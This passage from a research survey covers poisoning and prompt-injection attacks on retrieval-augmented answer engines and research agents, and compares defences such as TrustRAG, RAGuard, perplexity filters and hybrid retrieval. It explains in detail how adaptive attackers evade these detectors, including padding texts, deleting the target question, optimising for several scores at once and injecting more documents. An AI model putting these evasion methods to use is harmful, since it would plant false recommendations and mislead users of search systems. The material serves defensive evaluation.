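| Agent | Runs that returned the altered snippet | Reports naming the invented entity, when the snippet was returned | Reports naming it, all runs |
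|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

Agents that received the snippet named the invented entity in 38% to 51% of their reports. Over all runs, the rate was lower, at 22% to 37%, because the search engine often returned other pages. When agents received the snippet, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in no more than 30%.

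The attack also worked when the agents received whole Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of each thread. These words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, and the agents named the entity in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved an altered thread.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov examined only which sources commercial agents cited. They did not attack these agents end to end, because they would have had to publish false content on the web. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations by Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those by OpenAI Deep Research. An agent may retrieve pages that it doesn't cite, so these figures don't show how vulnerable either product is.

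### Filtering the agent's sources, input and output

The researchers tested source blocking on Co-STORM by excluding eight platforms with user-generated content. The agent did not search for replacements, and the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model's average rating of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

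Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that blocking stops the attack but degrades the reports. Blocking was bound to stop the attack in their test, because every page they had altered was on a blocked platform. They did not report a new attack with blocking in place, for example through a small forum missing from the blocklist. They measured only a very small loss of quality, but they warn that their ratings mostly reflect how well the agent's language model writes. The score could therefore stay the same even if a report lost the only first-hand account of a problem.

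To test input filtering, the researchers compared 300 snippets containing injected text with 300 clean ones of similar length. GPT-2 found the injected snippet more predictable in about 68% of pairs, so a filter that discards text with high perplexity would mostly remove clean snippets. Two related measures did no better. The researchers also considered having a language model examine each snippet. This would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if the agent checked only user-generated pages, or by 33% to 61% if it checked every page. They did not report how many injected snippets this would catch, so it remains only a possible defence.

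A test of output filtering compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. Their average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, while clean reports on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.72 to 0.80 to one another. The manipulated reports therefore did not stand out. But the clean reports compared with one another answered differently worded questions, which probably made them less similar, so comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. The test also measured whole reports, in which one added name changes little, so it doesn't show whether a filter could find that name by looking for recommendations with only one source.

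### What a list of trusted sources excludes

A search engine can use provenance, the record of where a document comes from, to block certain sources or, more strictly, to admit only those on an approved list. An approved list can stop a well-written false document that passes every test of its text and embedding, as long as the attacker can't publish on an approved site.

The list also excludes people who know something that no institution has published. Someone who has just cancelled an internet contract may describe the process better than the provider does. The Cornell Tech data suggest that how much this exclusion matters varies by topic. Depending on the agent, between 8 and 48 user-generated pages came up repeatedly for questions about cancelling one provider's service, compared with at most one for weight-loss supplements. An operator could therefore apply a strict list to medical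 questions and a more open one to consumer advice. However, the attack usually worked on consumer advice questions, so the more open list would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Approval doesn't guarantee that a page is true. As with trust based on links, an attacker can exploit a site's reputation by adding text to one of its pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

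An operator can also use provenance to give each source one vote, rather than to exclude sources. If eight injected documents come from one account and two legitimate ones come from separate publishers, the false claim loses two to one instead of winning eight to two. An answer engine could similarly require a second, independent source before recommending a business mentioned in only one forum comment. An attacker could respond by using several accounts or websites, but that would take more work, particularly if each needed a history of ordinary posts. Requiring a second source would also hide a good restaurant that has only one review, and in a company's index it would fail when one engineer has written the only manual for a machine.

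## How defences perform against attackers who adapt to them

Many of the results so far come from tests in which the attacker ignored the defence. Estimating how long a defence is likely to last requires a test in which the attacker adapts to it.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test of a defence meets four conditions:

- The researchers set the threshold using legitimate documents, then leave it alone. An operator can't tune a threshold to an attack that nobody has seen yet.
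- The attacker knows how the defence works and can change the attack in response.
- The researchers measure success after filtering. A document that passes the filter but no longer ranks high, or has lost its false claim, has achieved nothing.
- The researchers also run the defence without an attack, to find out how much it harms ordinary search.

Published tests are often incomplete. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences for answer engines and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests a single-document attack against five defences, but it is not an adaptive test because it doesn't assume that the attacker knows which defence is running.

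### One detector at four thresholds

Suppose a detector gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags everything at or above a threshold. The table shows invented results for legitimate documents, an original attack and a version of that attack adapted to the detector.

| Threshold | Legitimate documents flagged | Original attack caught | Adapted attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.1% | 95% | 2% |
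| 60 | 1% | 99% | 40% |
| 40 | 5% | 100% | 85% |
| 20 | 40% | 100% | 99% |

At a threshold of 80, the detector performs very well against the original attack but is useless against the adapted one. At 20, it catches nearly all of the adapted attack but also filters out four in ten legitimate documents. Changing the threshold does not change the scores, so the AUC for the adapted attack is about 0.95 whichever threshold the operator picks.

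Kumar and Sahaym's own detector failed in a very similar way when they padded injected medical texts to an ordinary length with shuffled words from legitimate ones. It had learned to treat short texts as suspicious, and at the threshold it actually used, it missed 98.6% of the padded texts. The AUC was still 0.953, and a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate documents would have cut the misses to 32.1%. An operator could lower the threshold, but only after noticing that the attack had changed.

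### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 published attacks against seven defences under the same conditions, using five question collections and two enlarged versions of each. Some attacks plant a false answer, while others make the engine refuse to answer. For each kind, the researchers chose 100 target questions per collection. Contriever retrieved five texts by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer.

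The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four attacks on Natural Questions. InstructRAG prompts the language model to explain how the documents support its answer and to rely on its own knowledge if they don't help.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Norm filter | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62 | 60 | 61 | 57 | 31 | 5 |
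| Instruction to give a false answer | 94 | 94 | 94 | 41 | 28 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK, built so that each text works alone | 88 | 89 | 89 | 62 | 26 | 4 |
| Instruction to refuse | 85 | 85 | 85 | 7 | 53 | 1 |

The perplexity and norm filters made almost no difference. The norm filter could do little because the retriever used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Switching to the dot product raised the success rate of one attack, Phantom, from 0% to 97%.

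TrustRAG did best, limiting each of the 13 attacks on this collection to a success rate of at most 6%. But it also made ordinary answers less accurate. The Phantom attack failed completely under cosine similarity, so its results approximate a test without an attack. In those results, accuracy was 99% with no defence and 82% with TrustRAG. In the logs, TrustRAG's first stage often removed all five retrieved texts even when every one was legitimate.

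The researchers enlarged the collections by adding texts that supported the correct answer. Adding five texts per target question cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 cut it to 3%. CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded in 50% of cases with five added texts and 20% with 30. These results are an optimistic estimate of how much a richer corpus can help, because each added text began with the exact target question, and an operator would have to guess which questions an attacker will choose.

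The benchmark compares defences fairly, but it uses attacks from earlier papers that were not adapted to the defence being tested. TrustRAG's low rates therefore meet only some of the four conditions.

### Small changes to the planted text

Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the target question that opens each of PoisonedRAG's passages. In a corpus of about 24,000 documents, the retriever still found 93% of the passages.

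The deletion raised RAGuard's miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%. This filter, which is not the 2026 defence of the same name, looks for texts whose two halves differ unusually in predictability or whose similarity to the query is suspicious. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which proposed the filter, had reported that it remained highly effective after GPT-4 or human writers paraphrased the injected texts. A paraphrase may keep the question in some form, which would leave the filter's main clue in place. Kumar and Sahaym used their own version of RAGuard and only 40 test questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is large.

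TrustRAG's clustering stage held up better when the question was deleted from the injected texts. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five results and found that it removed 99.0% of the injected texts with the question and 85.0% without it. In the first case, nearly all the results were injected and the language model was left with no documents for 84 of 100 questions, so the 99.0% is less impressive than it looks. On medical texts, padding with shuffled words raised the clustering stage's miss rate from 0% to 82.7%. These tests did not include TrustRAG's second stage, the self-check.

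RAGDefender also looks for groups of similar texts. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that it held up better than rival defences when the injected passages were less alike, used synonyms or had different sentence structures. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code on the top five results, it removed 71.4% of PoisonedRAG's passages that contained the question and 59.6% of those that did not.

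### Errors that a defence adds

A defence can also cause an engine to give false answers. Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested for this in *Prevented is Not Protected* by having the engine answer each question four times, with and without the defence, both when passages had been injected and when they had not.

How well TrustRAG appears to work can depend on whether researchers count all replies that mention the attacker's false answer or only those that endorse it. On HotpotQA, with one injected passage per question, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 of 100 replies but made it appear in 20 others, so the number of replies containing it stayed at 60. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 replies that had changed and confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the additions, because the other 14 replies mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it. When a language model judged whether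 each reply endorsed the false answer, the rate was 35% without a defence and 11% with TrustRAG.

Telling the language model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of replies endorsing the false answer from 35% to 61%.

Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. When one of the five results was an injected passage, the detector intercepted 59 of 60 replies containing the false answer. It intercepted none when all five were injected, so an attacker could defeat it by injecting more documents.

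### Light filters and combined defences

SilentRetrieval, Qian's fluent attack, was hard to detect automatically. The table gives the percentage of injected documents that each of four detectors caught. The last detector measures how far an embedding lies from those of typical documents, allowing for how much those embeddings normally vary in each direction.

| Detector | Attack by Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | Attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif | SilentRetrieval |
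|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 12.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3 | 71.4 | 24.6 | 14.2 |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 34.2 |
| Embedding distance | 72.4 | 58.9 | 38.4 | 31.6 |

About 5% of legitimate passages in Natural Questions have a perplexity above 50, so a filter that catches 8.7% of the injected ones is hardly better than chance. Qian gives no false-positive rates for the other three detectors, so their higher detection rates may just be due to stricter thresholds.

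Qian concludes that light filters are not enough and that defences work best in combination. The next table shows how often the engine endorsed the false answer on Natural Questions. Hybrid retrieval combines BM25 with dense retrieval. The isolation defence is modelled on RobustRAG and takes a majority vote. For the adaptive attack, Qian added the reranker's score to the optimisation. When the engine used hybrid retrieval, Qian also added a score for shared words.

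| Defence | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| Hybrid retrieval | 52.3% | Not tested |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| Isolation, five documents | 38.2% | Not tested |
| Hybrid retrieval, reranker and isolation, five documents | 25.6% | Not tested |
| The same with ten documents | 21.3% | Not tested |

The two strongest combinations took 6 and 11 times as long as an undefended system. Qian does not report how they affected the accuracy of ordinary answers.

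Isolation failed surprisingly often, given that the attacker had only one vote in five. As with RobustRAG, the other documents may often have lacked the answer. Without a defence, injecting three documents per question raised the attack's success rate to 69.2%. Under isolation, three documents could outvote the other two. Qian did not test this three-document attack against isolation, so the best results in the table apply only to an attacker who ignores the defence.

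### Hybrid retrieval

In *Semantic Chameleon*, hybrid retrieval looks much stronger than in Qian's tests. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, first scales the dense and BM25 scores for each query to between 0 and 1, then calculates

hybrid score = α × dense score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

With α at 0.7, a relevant document with a dense score of 0.8 and a BM25 score of 1 gets a combined score of 0.86. An injected document with a dense score of 1 but few of the query's words might have a BM25 score of 0.1, so it gets 0.73 and ranks lower. If the attacker adds more of the query's words and raises the BM25 score to 0.9, the injected document gets 0.97 and ranks first.

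Thornton's attack uses two documents, one mostly harmless and one carrying the malicious instructions, and the engine has to retrieve both. In the last column of the table, the documents must also appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries, which helps them go unnoticed.

| Attack and retrieval method | Documents in the corpus | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and rarely seen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
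| Optimised for dense retrieval, tested on dense | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Optimised for dense retrieval, tested on hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised for both, tested on hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 20% to 44% |

Hybrid retrieval stopped all 50 of the original attacks. Thornton then added keywords to the documents in 25 different ways, and every attempt failed. But when Thornton optimised the documents for both of the scores that hybrid retrieval combines at once, the engine retrieved both documents every time. Testing only the keyword attacks would have made the defence seem to survive an adaptive attack.

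The adaptive attack did better against hybrid retrieval (20% to 44%) than the original attack did against dense retrieval (6%), probably partly because it was tested on a smaller corpus, where the injected documents had far less competition. Thornton compares the 20% to 44% with a figure of 38% for dense retrieval and presents it as evidence that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks harder. The 38% isn't comparable, because it leaves out how often the documents appear for other queries. The experiment doesn't show how much hybrid retrieval hinders an adaptive attacker in a corpus of realistic size, and Thornton did not measure how hybrid retrieval affects ordinary search.

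Hybrid retrieval helped much less in Qian's study. SilentRetrieval's documents still reached the top ten for 79.2% of queries, compared with 84.6% under dense retrieval. Those documents start from a real passage on the subject, so they probably share many words with the query.

### Documents made for another corpus

Thornton also tested how much an attacker needs to know, using 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. The vendor's system never retrieved attack documents made for more general corpora, but it ranked them first or second after Thornton optimised them with the system's embedding model.

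The test covered only three scenarios, which involved a VPN, a firewall and software that detects intrusions on computers. Zero successes out of three is compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The general documents had also been optimised for a different embedding model, so the test can't show whether they failed because of the corpus or the model.

Using a model unfamiliar to the attacker doesn't always protect a search engine. SilentRetrieval documents made to target Contriever reached the top ten for 57.2% to 72.8% of queries on five other retrievers, two of them commercial. Each started from a passage in the target corpus, which may explain why the documents transferred much better than the gibberish passages in earlier tests. The vendor's model was the popular MiniLM, so an attacker might well have guessed it.

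The type of corpus also affects detection. Thornton tested four detectors on Wikipedia articles and on questions and answers about computer security. The table gives their best F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of injected documents caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| What the detector looks for | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
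| An embedding far from the corpus average | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Pairs of documents that often appear together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval mainly for sensitive queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but are normal on a security forum. The last detector held up best because it depends on which queries retrieve a document. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it caught 66.7% of injected documents on Wikipedia but only 16.7% on the forum. Thornton did not test any of the four detectors against an attacker who knew about it.

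### The strongest adaptive test of each check

The table lists the strongest adaptive test found for each main check, including simple edits that remove a clue the check relies on. "None found" marks checks that apparently nobody has tested this way.

| Check | What it measures | Strongest adaptive test found | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web spam classifier | Repetition and word patterns | None found | – |
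| TrustRank | Links from trusted pages | None found | – |
| Perplexity filter | How predictable the wording is | Attack kept most of its success | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
| Readability judge | Whether the text makes sense | Judge caught none of the adapted texts | Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov |
| Classifier for inserted text | Resemblance to known insertions | None found | – |
| Retriever trained to discount insertions | Similarity to the query, with insertions penalised | None found | – |
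| Norm filter | Length of the embedding | Attack reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
| RAGPart and RAGMask | Dependence on a few words | None found | – |
| ProGRank | Stability of the score | Attack succeeded for at most 3.4% of queries, method not described | Its developers |
| Hub gate and batch checks | Number of queries matched, similarity within an upload | Attack took 4.5 of the top ten places on average | Pathak and Sharma, who proposed the gate |
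| Query-demand detector | Variety of queries that retrieve new documents | None found | – |
| RAGuard (2025) | Predictability of each half, similarity to the query | Filter missed 76.3% once the question was gone | Kumar and Sahaym |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar texts | Defence reportedly held up against varied wording | Its developers |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | Similarity between results | Filter missed 82.7% of padded texts | Kumar and Sahaym |
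| RobustRAG and isolation | Agreement between separate answers | None found | – |
| ReliabilityRAG | Contradictions between answers | Attack entered the selected group for 72.4% of queries, but accuracy did not fall | Its developers |
| Reranker | Query and document together | False answers rose from 46.8% to 51.2% | Qian |
| Hybrid retrieval | Shared words and embeddings | Engine always retrieved both documents, in a small corpus | Thornton |
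| Source blocking | Where a document comes from | None found | – |

Results depend on who runs the test. TrustRAG and RAGuard both did well when their own developers attacked them, but not when Kumar and Sahaym made simple changes to the injected texts. Developers may unintentionally make their attacks too weak, or fail to target the clue their own method depends on. They can also test their own work hard, as Pathak and Sharma did with their gate.

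### Passing several checks at once

No study found so far has required an attacker to get past a perplexity filter, a readability judge, an embedding test and a comparison of documents all at once, though a few have combined some of these defences.

Qian's adaptive attack on hybrid retrieval with a reranker had to satisfy the dense retriever, BM25 and the reranker while staying under a perplexity limit. It still reached the top ten for 71.6% of queries, compared with 84.6% when the engine had no defence, but each document took 51 minutes to make instead of 15. Pathak and Sharma's attack lost more of its effectiveness when it had to pass the hub gate and two batch checks, but all three defences use embeddings, so this was a narrower test.

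Kumar and Sahaym found that some ways of evading their detector reduce retrieval much more than others. When they removed the question from their medical texts and padded them to an ordinary length, the engine retrieved only 18% of them, and the detector missed all of those. They then took real medical passages, changed only the target fact and matched them in length to legitimate documents. The engine retrieved 95.8% of these, and the detector missed them all.
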